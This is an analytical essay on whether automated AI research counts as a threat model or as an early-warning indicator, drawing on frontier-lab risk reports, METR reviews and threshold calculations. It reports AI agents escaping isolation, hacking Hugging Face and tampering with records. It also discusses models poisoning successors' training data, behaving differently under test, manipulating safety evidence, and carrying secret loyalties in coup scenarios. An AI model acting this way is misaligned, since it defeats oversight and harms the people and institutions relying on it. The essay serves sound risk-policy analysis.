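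Some evidence supports parts of this pathway. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that AI systems can escape containment and try to hide their actions, but these agents had hacking tasks, not research tasks, and Chan and colleagues don't describe any attempt to influence a successor's training. On that step, Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports research in which some unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. That finding doesn't depend on the first model having intended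 to pass them on.

A company could try to catch poisoning by reviewing what its AI researchers do. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much there would be to review. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and 1,000 people do nothing but read at 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week. Then

AI output: 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million tokens a second, or about 1 trillion a day

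human reading: 1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 = 600 million words a week, or about 100 million a day.

The readers would get through about one part in ten thousand. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate and companies use it to run more agents, that share would fall about another hundredfold in four years.

The ratio alone doesn't prove much, since no manager reads everything their staff write. Lermen's better point is that people would have to rely on AI systems to summarise and check the work of other AI systems. Building a checker that deserves this trust is an unsolved problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

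Lermen also expects automation to help alignment research less than capability research. Capability has clear scores that AI researchers can work to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the best models went from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty is much harder to score, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If Lermen is right, automation would widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about controlling them, even if it sped up both kinds of research.

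### What a few months' lead would be worth

Anthropic's framework mentions a disrupted balance of power without explaining how AI research would cause it. Karnofsky describes how, with fast enough progress, a company or country only a few months ahead of the rest could end up with vastly more capable models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If overall AI progress tripled in speed, a four-month lead would amount to a year of progress at the old pace.

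Chan and colleagues worry that such a gap between states could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations. A rival that saw this coming might attack first, or threaten to, so the expectation of an intelligence explosion could cause damage even if one never took place. Toner and colleagues call increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise", although the experts at their workshop disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were.

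A single company could also be a threat. Davidson argues that even a company that develops AI safely could gain huge and illegitimate power if it tightly controlled an AI workforce that could out-think millions of top experts. Chan and colleagues suggest that whoever had privileged access to the best systems could gain power by using them to persuade key officials. They also suggest that in the longer run, if AI did the work of soldiers or civil servants, someone who wanted to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

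These outcomes depend on the leader staying ahead. Leaks or discoveries by rivals could close the gap, and Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI abilities might preserve existing checks on power.

### Karnofsky's test for a tripwire

Karnofsky's "tripwires" are capability thresholds at which a company should delay developing or releasing a model if costly precautions aren't ready. He gives five criteria for choosing one, and automated AI research meets some better than others.

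Automated AI research easily meets the criterion that the ability might emerge relatively soon. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It also meets the criterion that the precautions should be hard to put in place, which matters because a company can simply adopt easy ones early. Karnofsky thinks that companies would ideally protect these models from the strongest espionage programmes and have a plan for detecting AI systems that seek power.

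A tripwire also needs a plausible threat model, which Karnofsky defines as a risk that the AI model would pose "by default, if widely deployed" without safeguards. The accounts of lost control and concentrated power are plausible, but they have little to do with wide deployment, since a company could face these dangers while using the model only internally. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release.

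Karnofsky also wants the description of a tripwire to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. He describes an AI that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar total cost, or one that dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–24. This gives testers some guidance, since they can build tasks from researchers' real work and track the overall pace of progress. But it can take months to tell whether a piece of research is valuable. A forecaster whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a deeper problem, which is that making a threshold more concrete also moves it further from the abstract risk behind it.

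The remaining criterion is high potential damage. Karnofsky looks for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. He can cite the cost of COVID-19 for biological weapons, but he has no precedent for automated AI research and offers no figure. He calls the risks from power-seeking AI and global power imbalances "speculative and highly debatable", and his case relies on how much would be at stake if they materialized.

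Other entries on the list share this weakness. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, also finds the damage from cyberattacks hard to estimate and thinks the case for including them is probably weaker than for some other risks. By his criteria, automated AI research belongs on the list about as much as cyberattacks do, and less than biological weapons do.

### The objection that every story ends in another harm

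Most of these accounts still end with a virus, a cyberattack, a war or an AI system out of control. Scribner writes that the threshold for self-improving AI "doesn't represent danger by itself". In a March 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR listed automated AI research among abilities that "would amplify risks from AI systems". A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said, "It just speeds up other threat models." If so, automated AI research seems to be a reason to worry more about other threats rather than a separate threat model.

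People who treat automated AI research as a threat model mostly agree that it amplifies other AI risks, but they don't think this disqualifies it as a threat model. In 18 of the 25 interviews, researchers described it as amplifying other AI risks, and 20 of the 25 researchers named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 13 did both. One researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry".

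The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most of those who accepted had either published on the subject, joined related workshops or come through personal contacts. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute goes well beyond this evidence when it writes that experts "agree" that the race to build self-improving AI will rapidly create uncontrollable systems. But the interviews show that people can call something an amplifier without giving it a lower priority.

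Proponents reply that a hazard that disables the response to every harm deserves its own entry. An insurer wouldn't list "things happening faster" beside fire and flood, but it would want to know about a firefighters' strike. The strike would make every fire worse, and fireproofing one building wouldn't end it. Similarly, a company could train its models to refuse all questions about viruses and still be unable to test new models as fast as its AI researchers produced them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this danger in September 2026, when he warned that self-improving AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

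The insurer would have to avoid charging once for the strike and again for the fires it made worse. It would also want to know how bad the strike was, because sprinklers and smoke alarms would be a poor substitute if no fire engines came at all. If the engines only took twice as long to arrive, owners could install sprinklers in advance, and the insurer might reasonably focus on fires again.

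## The case for treating it as an indicator of how much time remains

If faster research mainly makes familiar dangers arrive sooner, a company could prepare for them directly and use AI's research ability to judge how long it has. No single document makes this whole argument, so the version below is pieced together from several, and most of their authors stop short of its conclusion.

1. A threat model must name a harm and a route to it.
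2. Automated AI research names a rate of change, with no harm or route of its own.
3. Its danger comes from other abilities, such as help with biological weapons, which arrive sooner when research speeds up.
4. Companies should therefore use it to decide how often to test for those abilities and how early to prepare for them.

### Where the premises come from

The requirement to name a harm and a route to it is the least controversial part. OpenAI won't track a category without an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is stricter, defining an ability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Testers should be able to name the outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, and the bottleneck the model removes.

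CSIS describes an actor who must gain a series of capabilities before a harm becomes feasible, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the practical work. AI had helped novices with planning, but they were still well short of being able to cause the harm.

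Automated AI research adds no rung to such a ladder, though a later model that it helps to build might.

In an earlier version of its policy, before it split the research threshold in two, Anthropic specified who would benefit from help with weapons (people with basic technical backgrounds) and what they would do (obtain and deploy a weapon). It also explained that this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage. For research, it mentioned only a junior researcher's skills and a faster pace of progress. The current version supports the argument less because it mentions international security and the balance of power.

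METR described automated AI research as an amplifier, and Google called it a "cross-cutting risk factor". Both descriptions support the claim that the danger comes from other abilities. Anterola and colleagues agree that faster progress would worsen every kind of misuse.

They also think automation could add to the risk of losing control of AI systems, which could end in catastrophe even if nobody misuses them. Anyone defending the indicator view then has to treat loss of control as another threat that automated research brings closer, with its own tests and threshold. This is reasonable, since Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems, but it only works if a company can assess that threat without looking at how much of the research its AI systems do. Apollo Research's account of a scheming model that corrupts its successors suggests that a company can't do this.

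Suppose a company tests its models for biological ability every six months and expects a dangerous model after a year of progress at the normal pace. If the pace doubles, that model would arrive in six months. The company would have to test every three months to cover the same amount of progress between tests. A protection that takes nine months to build would be three months late, even if work on it began at once. CSIS also recommends recurring tests, with a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

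### Expected harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, comes closest to putting the distinction into practice. It aims to set minimum thresholds that outsiders could check at any company. Companies word their thresholds so differently that outsiders can't easily compare them, and a company with a weak threshold puts pressure on its rivals to relax theirs.

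For cyberattacks, the paper puts numbers into its equation for expected harm. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten types of attack, then estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add if it were open to the public. For ransomware and similar attacks on large organisations, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. AI adds a tenth as many again, 60% of the added attempts succeed, and each success costs $4 million:

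50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion in damage specified in California's SB 53 and calculate that safeguards would have to cut the exposure to about 1.5% of what open public access would bring. They warn that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while their total covers a year. They also stress that most of the inputs are their own illustrative estimates.

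The same equation applies to biology, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much damage they do. Because nobody can fill in the equation for biology, the contrast with AI research, which has no equation, is smaller than it first seems.

The cyber model's equation wouldn't transfer to automated AI research because its estimate of harm depends heavily on who can use the AI system. The estimate rises to nearly $136 billion a year if the developer publishes the weights, and falls below $10 million if the developer keeps the system for internal use. Automated AI research happens almost entirely inside companies, so a formula built to count outsiders' attacks would rate it as close to harmless.

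Anterola and colleagues give two reasons for not modelling the harm from automated AI research, and only one supports the category-error argument. In a summary table they write that "no single harm pathway applies", which is roughly the claim that argument depends on. In the main text they write that such modelling is "not currently feasible" because the phenomenon has no precedent, which is a gap in knowledge that someone may later fill. The paper shows that a threshold can work without specifying a harm pathway, but it doesn't show that no pathway exists.

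### Testing for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues had no harm to calculate, so they looked for the least demanding threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all implicitly accepted. They settled on a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for three months or more.

The fivefold figure is OpenAI's, with "several months" read as three. It looks much higher than Anthropic's doubling, but the paper compares the two by how much extra progress each implies:

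double the pace for a year: (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress

five times the pace for three months: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of extra progress.

This assumes that both companies measure against the same baseline. Google's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit either.

Checking the threshold takes three steps, the first of which is choosing a measure of AI progress. Anterola and colleagues chose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks of varying difficulty. A single benchmark stops being useful once models score near the top, but the index keeps working as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard. They also considered METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, but by May 2026 it included only a few tasks that the best models couldn't do. The index only has to show how fast scores are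 changing, so it doesn't need to capture everything a model can do.

The baseline is the slope of a line fitted to a company's past scores. The period has to be fixed, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If the baseline were updated with new scores, steadily accelerating progress would raise the trend along with the scores, and a break might never appear however much the models had improved.

This historical baseline fits the newer version of Anthropic's policy better than the one the paper used. Anterola and colleagues quote version 3.2, which compares progress only with the rate expected without significant help from AI. Anthropic had by then moved to version 3.4, which adds a comparison with past progress.

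The last step compares the newest model with an earlier one from the same company. The current rate is the gain in score divided by the time between the two releases. If that rate is at least five times the baseline and the releases are at least three months apart, the company has crossed the threshold. If a company releases models more often than every three months, its newest model has to be compared with one from further back.

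Anterola and colleagues tried this on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they went back to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. For the baseline they used the rise from 122 to 138 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 357 days:

current rate: (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

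baseline: (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.66.

Anthropic had made a 16-point gain in 134 days, when the same gain had once taken it 357 days. Mythos Preview was still well below the threshold and would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 instead, and ignoring the three-month rule, gives a ratio of 3.29, which is still too low.

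These figures are rough. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart in Anthropic's documentation, and Anthropic selected the benchmarks itself. The baseline in the example is a line between two models rather than a fitted trend.

The bigger problem is that the threshold would be reached late. If Anthropic had kept up a ratio of 2.66 for a full year, it would have exceeded the doubling in its own policy without meeting the fivefold test. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum standard that no company could reasonably refuse. The delay makes their method better as a shared minimum than as an early warning.

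The method also can't show whether AI caused the speedup. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also jumped and whether the company has started using more computing power. But they add that faster progress "could be concerning in itself" and might deserve extra safety measures whatever the cause, since biological and cyber risks would grow with it.

In its purest form, the indicator view treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as equally important whether it comes from new chips or from automated researchers. The concern is then the speed, and automation is only one of its causes. The cause still matters for predicting what happens next, because automation can feed back on itself in a way that buying chips can't.

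### An ability that every developer wants

Companies are trying to automate AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that one was a few years away. By contrast, no AI company has announced a target date for models that can help novices build weapons.

This affects what anyone can learn from a test result. When a company finds that its model could guide a novice through making a virus, it has learned that something has gone wrong, or at least that it needs a safeguard. It can train the model to refuse such requests, and few customers will miss the help. But a model that can run experiments unaided is a sign that the company's plan is on schedule. The model does the same things, such as writing code and fixing crashed training runs, whether the outcome will be a cure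 for a disease or a race that nobody can control. The outcome depends on how fast the whole company is moving, what the next model can do and whether the AI system has goals of its own, none of which a test of research ability measures.

The same facts make the ability to automate AI research a good indicator of how much time remains. Since developers are deliberately working towards it, the open question is when they will get there, and someone preparing for other dangers would most like to know that date.

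Usefulness alone doesn't determine whether a capability is a threat or an indicator, because cyber skills are useful and still count as a threat. CSIS notes that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Attackers can use the same skills, and cyberattack belongs on a list of threats because anyone can describe the attacker, the victim and the loss. The generality of AI research strengthens the case for calling it an indicator only if it really lacks such a pathway to harm.

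### A crossed threshold with low risk

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of treating automated AI research as an early-warning indicator. The review, published on 5 November, covered a report Anthropic had released in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. METR also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

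These two findings would be hard to reconcile if the threshold marked the start of the danger, but they fit together easily if it marks a point some way before that. METR was also willing to dispute a claim of low risk when it found the argument weak. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February report, concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low.

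Still, METR's finding supports the category-error argument less than it appears to. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the August report, the report presents automated research as one of three threat models, alongside misalignment in high-stakes settings and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Someone who considers automated AI research a threat can also want an early warning of it, as Davidson does when he uses a doubled pace of software progress as the warning sign.

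The warning may also be about more automation rather than weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses METR's findings on Anthropic to estimate how much time remains before full recursive self-improvement. By what he calls a naive extrapolation, it may be less than a year. But according to the category-error argument, full recursive self-improvement is not a threat in itself.

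### Paying for a warning, and acting on it

An indicator that isn't tied to a particular harm may not justify expensive measures. Companies can defend the cost of protecting a model from foreign spies, or of delaying a release, by pointing to what would happen otherwise. They can't defend the threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* this way, because its fivefold figure came from what companies had already agreed to, and the method doesn't estimate how much worse the world is at five times the trend than at two. Towns do evacuate when a river gauge passes a mark, but officials can choose that mark from records of past floods, and there are no such records for AI research.

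The best answer is that an indicator can borrow its justification from the harms it brings closer. The cyber estimate and the trend test come from the same paper, and although Anterola and colleagues don't combine them, it's easy to do. Anthropic reached Mythos Preview's score 223 days sooner than it would have at the old pace (357 − 134). If a model with that ability adds $67.9 billion of harm a year when anyone can use it, having it 223 days early adds

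$67.9 billion × 223 ÷ 365 = about $41 billion.

This figure uses illustrative inputs and assumes free public access and defenders who gain nothing from the faster research, so the real one could be far lower. But even a hundredth of it would pay for a great deal of extra testing. The calculation works for cyberattacks because there is an existing estimate of their harm to use. There is no such estimate yet for biology or loss of control, so a company that counted only the harms it could price would spend too little if biological harms or loss of control turned out to be the worst.

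The other half of the objection is that people may ignore an indicator when it fires, and events in autumn 2026 give some reason to worry about this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup of its research was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Reaching a factor of two causes no harm by itself, so little stops a company from treating a borderline figure as below the threshold. Outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's reading either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic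 in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic then declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company, in a filing on 10 November, said it based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The statement about future models matters more for an indicator, because the purpose of the warning is to prepare for them.

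A warning can be accurate and widely reported without slowing anyone down. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported the doubled pace alongside Amodei's own appeals to slow the technology down. One obvious reason for a single company to keep going is that its rivals might not stop.

However, none of this counts specifically against calling automated AI research an indicator. Anthropic was already calling it a threat model in August, when it reported that the speedup had "not yet" reached a factor of two.

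## Whether any harm remains once the other threats are counted

The argument for treating automated AI research as an indicator assumes that it causes no harm of its own. One way to check this is to identify the harmful event at the end of each proposed pathway, such as the release of a virus, and see whether another threat model already covers it. If one does, its safeguards must also be checked to see whether they would still be enough when research runs faster.

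If no other threat model covers the event, the harm is distinct. If another threat model covers it and that model's safeguards would still work once AI systems do the research, listing automated research as well counts the same harm twice. If those safeguards would fail, automated research still adds no new harm, but the failure is a reason to put safeguards around the research itself, which wouldn't be needed if automated research were only an indicator.

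The faster arrival of weapons abilities is the easiest case. The harm would come from someone releasing a biological or chemical agent, and Anthropic already has separate thresholds for known and novel agents. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on users who are exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights. A filter works just as well if the model arrives six months early, as long as the filter is ready. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), these safeguards were running for known agents. For novel agents, the company listed only continued testing, with filters as a possible later step. If research ran twice as fast, starting the work on novel agents sooner would probably be enough.

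It might not be enough in a much larger speedup. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, quotes what Anthropic considers the most acute version of the threat: effective compute growing by between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. At the normal rate in Anthropic's illustration, 9 times a year, that is

lower end: log 1,000 ÷ log 9 = 3.1 years of progress

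upper end: log 10,000,000,000 ÷ log 9 = 10.5 years of progress.

No company could plausibly do ten years of preparation in one. The event would still be the release of a weapon, but the obvious precaution would be to slow the research down.

The table gives the results for this case and three others.

| Pathway | Harmful event | Does another threat model cover it? | Would the existing safeguards hold? | Result |
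|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons abilities arrive sooner | Someone releases a weapon | Yes, biological and chemical weapons | Probably at double the pace, but not in an extreme speedup | Mostly counted twice |
| Misaligned AI corrupts its successors | A later model causes a catastrophe | Yes, misalignment | Only if companies strengthen them | Same harm, but the research needs safeguards |
| A company or faction gains decisive power | A coup | Not in Anthropic's reports | Some would make it worse | Distinct |
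| States race or strike because a rival is pulling ahead | An attack on the rival | Not in Anthropic's reports | Companies control few of the relevant safeguards | Distinct for a strike, counted twice for a race |

### What Anthropic's two sections assess

Anthropic's Risk Reports suit the test because they cover misaligned AI and automated research in separate sections. The February report called misaligned AI "sabotage", and by August the name had changed to "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

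In the misalignment section, Anthropic assesses whether the models it already has, including unreleased ones, might use their access to do lasting damage on their own. The August report lists eight ways this could happen, including leaving weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to exploit and poisoning the data on which future models train. The misalignment section therefore already covers the corruption of successor models, which is central to Apollo Research's account of automated AI research.

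In the research section, Anthropic assesses whether its models could replace its researchers or have greatly sped up progress. It lists three concerns, which are almost the same in both reports:

- **Power.** Rapid progress could change who holds power within and between countries.
- **Dangerous goals.** AI models that do much of the research could develop such goals and use new technology to cause unlimited harm, up to humanity losing control of civilization.
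- **Acceleration.** AI progress could become so fast that it brings on a very broad set of risks, including some that the reports don't discuss.

The ratings for the two sections can change independently. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Incidents like these are evidence about how models behave when they have access to real systems, not about whether a model could replace a research team.

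Suppose misalignment were completely solved, so that no present or future model had goals its developers didn't intend. The concern about dangerous goals would disappear from the research section. The concern about acceleration would shrink to weapons (which have their own section), cyberattacks (which Anthropic leaves out of its core threats), and risks nobody has identified yet. The concern about power would remain in full. Anthropic wrote in February that acceleration could disrupt the balance of power even "if under human control".

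Anthropic's recommended safeguards fit this result. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a developer whose models cross the research threshold should be able to argue that neither outsiders nor insiders can use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic describes the measures against outsiders and dangerous goals as stricter versions of those it recommends for weapons and misalignment. Only the measures against insiders are new, and they apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO".

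### Where misalignment and automated research overlap

Misalignment and automated research are harder to separate than the two headings suggest. In February, Anthropic judged the harm from sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of the catastrophes in the research section. If their chance is *p* and the loss is *V*, an increase of 50% means

expected harm without sabotage: *p* × *V*

expected harm added by sabotage: 0.5 × *p* × *V*.

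This is why Anthropic put the potential impact of sabotage close to that of automated research. Here automated research is the harm and misalignment makes it worse, which is the reverse of what the category-error argument assumes. Anyone who deleted the section on automated research would have to list its catastrophes, such as loss of control and seizure of power, somewhere else.

The two sections also seem to leave out AI researchers that damage their successors through carelessness. In February, the sabotage threat included innocent mistakes by AI models in high-stakes work, but by August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. The research section mentions only models with dangerous goals. Mowshowitz thinks this gap matters because he saw mostly incidental harm in the OpenAI hacking incident, including damage to the training process. Anthropic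 could close it without a separate threat model for research by putting mistakes back into the misalignment section.

The safeguards are a bigger problem, because when AI systems do much of a company's research, they may also produce much of the evidence that its models are safe. Anthropic warns that AI systems could manipulate this evidence and recommends very high standards for checking it. This risk comes from automation, not speed, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate sources of risk. So the harm belongs under misalignment, but the company still has to monitor how much of its research AI systems do and apply safeguards to that research.

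The Risk Reports give very little detail on the concern about power. Mowshowitz expected the 186-page August report to explain what could go wrong once AI replaced Anthropic's researchers, but found only the brief list of concerns. He would like the threat model set out in detail, although he accepts that agreeing there is a risk may be enough for the report's purposes.

### A coup with an AI workforce

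Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) supplies many of the missing steps. It considers a coup in which a small group, or even one person, seizes control of a state. It describes three ways plotters could use AI to get around the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help.

One is open loyalty to a leader. For example, a head of state might insist that robot soldiers obey the commander-in-chief, and a military rushing to keep up with a rival might buy the robots without settling how they should respond to illegal orders.

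Another danger is secret loyalty. A chief executive could replace the company's staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some of them were running military equipment. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence.

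The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the best AI systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a political takeover. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Automated AI research matters more for some of these threats than for others. Robot soldiers could be loyal to a president whether humans or AIs designed them. Where the threat is exclusive access, automated research widens the gap between the leading company and everyone else. In the secret-loyalty scenario, automated research is one of the steps, because it replaces all the human researchers whom a chief executive would otherwise have to deceive or recruit, and who might go to the police.

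Solving misalignment wouldn't prevent a coup. Forethought points out that developers who knew how to align AI could align it to one person. If anything, a plotter would have more reason to go ahead if the AI systems could be trusted. Anthropic's misalignment section doesn't address this risk. In August, Anthropic judged the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low and analyzed only misalignment that arises naturally. As Mowshowitz reads it, part of the reasoning is that people who tampered with a model probably wouldn't intend a catastrophe. That offers little reassurance about a coup, because someone who wants to rule a country may not see a coup as a catastrophe.

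Some existing safeguards would even help the plotters. The simplest way to keep a dangerous model from terrorists is not to release it, but this leaves the company's leaders with exclusive access. Anthropic's "Model 2" is a mild example. Staff used it heavily in August, and Axios reported that the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 was only slightly more capable than Anthropic's best public model, so it gave the company little extra power. A company whose internal models were years ahead would gain much more. Forethought recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent groups, checking models for secret loyalties, and building security that even senior executives can't bypass.

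Anthropic's proposed measures against insiders are similar to some of these, but they are among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Its own plan is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They share it with the board and the trust that oversees the company, but this is still an awkward arrangement for a safeguard meant to restrain the chief executive.

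In February, Anthropic wasn't really assessing this risk. It rated the whole research threat "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the research, and its precautions were to keep testing for research ability and dangerous goals. Neither kind of test would detect an executive giving improper instructions to an obedient model.

The coup scenario, which Forethought published in April 2025, depends on AI systems that are better than top human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking. Forethought described these abilities as far beyond the AI of the time. Rival companies with similar models would make a coup harder, although Forethought thinks the risk would still be serious. But the scenario is a better threat model than "research speeds up" because it includes an actor, several steps and an event, and no other threat in Anthropic's reports covers them.

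### States that race or strike first

Anthropic's example of a shift in power between countries is an authoritarian regime that gains a self-reinforcing lead in AI. The regime could turn this into a lead in science and technology, and then into new means of waging war or watching its citizens. In February, Anthropic wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in its other threat models, but that it had no consensus on how likely this was.

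The danger depends on whether one side speeds up more than the other. Suppose that effective compute normally grows 9 times a year and that one country is four months ahead. The leader's advantage in effective compute would be

both at the normal pace: 9^(4/12) = 2.1 times

both at double the pace, still four months apart: 81^(4/12) = 4.3 times

only the leader at double the pace, after a year: 2.1 × 81 ÷ 9 = 19 times.

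Effective compute isn't military power, and the follower might steal or copy what it lacked. Still, the numbers illustrate how this pathway differs from the weapons pathway. A doubling everywhere would bring dangerous biological abilities much closer, but it would change the balance of power far less than a doubling in one country alone.

Anthropic's threshold is a poor measure of the harm because its acceleration test compares a company with its own past, not with its rivals. If two rivals doubled their pace together, both would cross the threshold, but their relative strength would change little. A company could also pull far ahead without crossing the threshold if it kept its usual pace while its competitors stalled.

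It isn't clear that faster research makes this danger worse. In February, Anthropic listed preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian regimes as one way acceleration might reduce AI risk. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead. China's government could make the same argument for its own lead, so whether a speedup counts as a danger or a protection depends on which country has it.

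Chan and colleagues warned that a rival might attack before the gap opened. A government that expects to be much weaker in a year has a reason to act while it still can, and the leader has no easy way to prove that it won't use its advantage. The rival might target the data centres where the research happens. This argument is based on incentives rather than past cases, so it is hard to say how likely such an attack is.

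Unlike a strike, a race isn't a harmful event in itself. If a country skips safety tests to catch up, the damage comes later, from a misaligned or stolen model, and other threat models already cover both. A strike would add a new kind of event to the list, and it could happen before anyone had automated AI research if a rival believed that someone was about to.

Early warnings could add to this danger. If a company announces that it has crossed its research threshold, its own government may start preparing for biological and cyber threats, but a foreign government may conclude that it is running out of time. Secrecy might be no better, because the foreign government could assume the worst.

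Companies can't do much about this alone. Better protection against theft keeps weapons-relevant models away from criminals, but it also preserves the lead that the rival fears. Agreements between governments, and ways to verify them, are more useful safeguards. Anthropic's policy hints at this when it acknowledges that developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't need to guard their model weights against one another.

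### How much of the category-error argument survives

Anthropic partly agrees that speed alone isn't a threat model. Its February report has a separate section, outside its four threat models, on how Anthropic might be speeding up other AI developers. There, Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether accelerating AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. This supports the premise that a rate of change does no harm by itself.

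Someone defending the category-error argument could also accept the last two pathways and propose adding coups and attacks between states to the list of threats. Automated AI research would then again have no harm of its own. This works fairly well for attacks between states, because governments would track the gap between countries, and a company's research ability would be one of several things that affect it.

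Guarding only against the final harm works less well for coups, because human researchers are one of the checks on a company's leaders, and automating the research removes that check. The safeguards therefore have to cover the research itself, including who can give the AI researchers instructions, who reads the logs, and who examines the next model for hidden loyalties. For comparison, a list of threats would name biological weapons rather than DNA orders, which harm nobody in themselves, but controlling those orders is still a sensible precaution. Automated AI research could likewise need its own controls even if it isn't on the list of harms.

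The test also favours the category-error argument in one respect, because a pathway fails unless someone can name the event it leads to. Anthropic's concern about acceleration includes risks that nobody has described yet. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that automated research could cause unlimited harm without dangerous goals, extreme speed or anything in particular going wrong. A claim that broad is hard to test and gives a company little idea of what to guard against, but a harm could still occur even if nobody can name it in advance.

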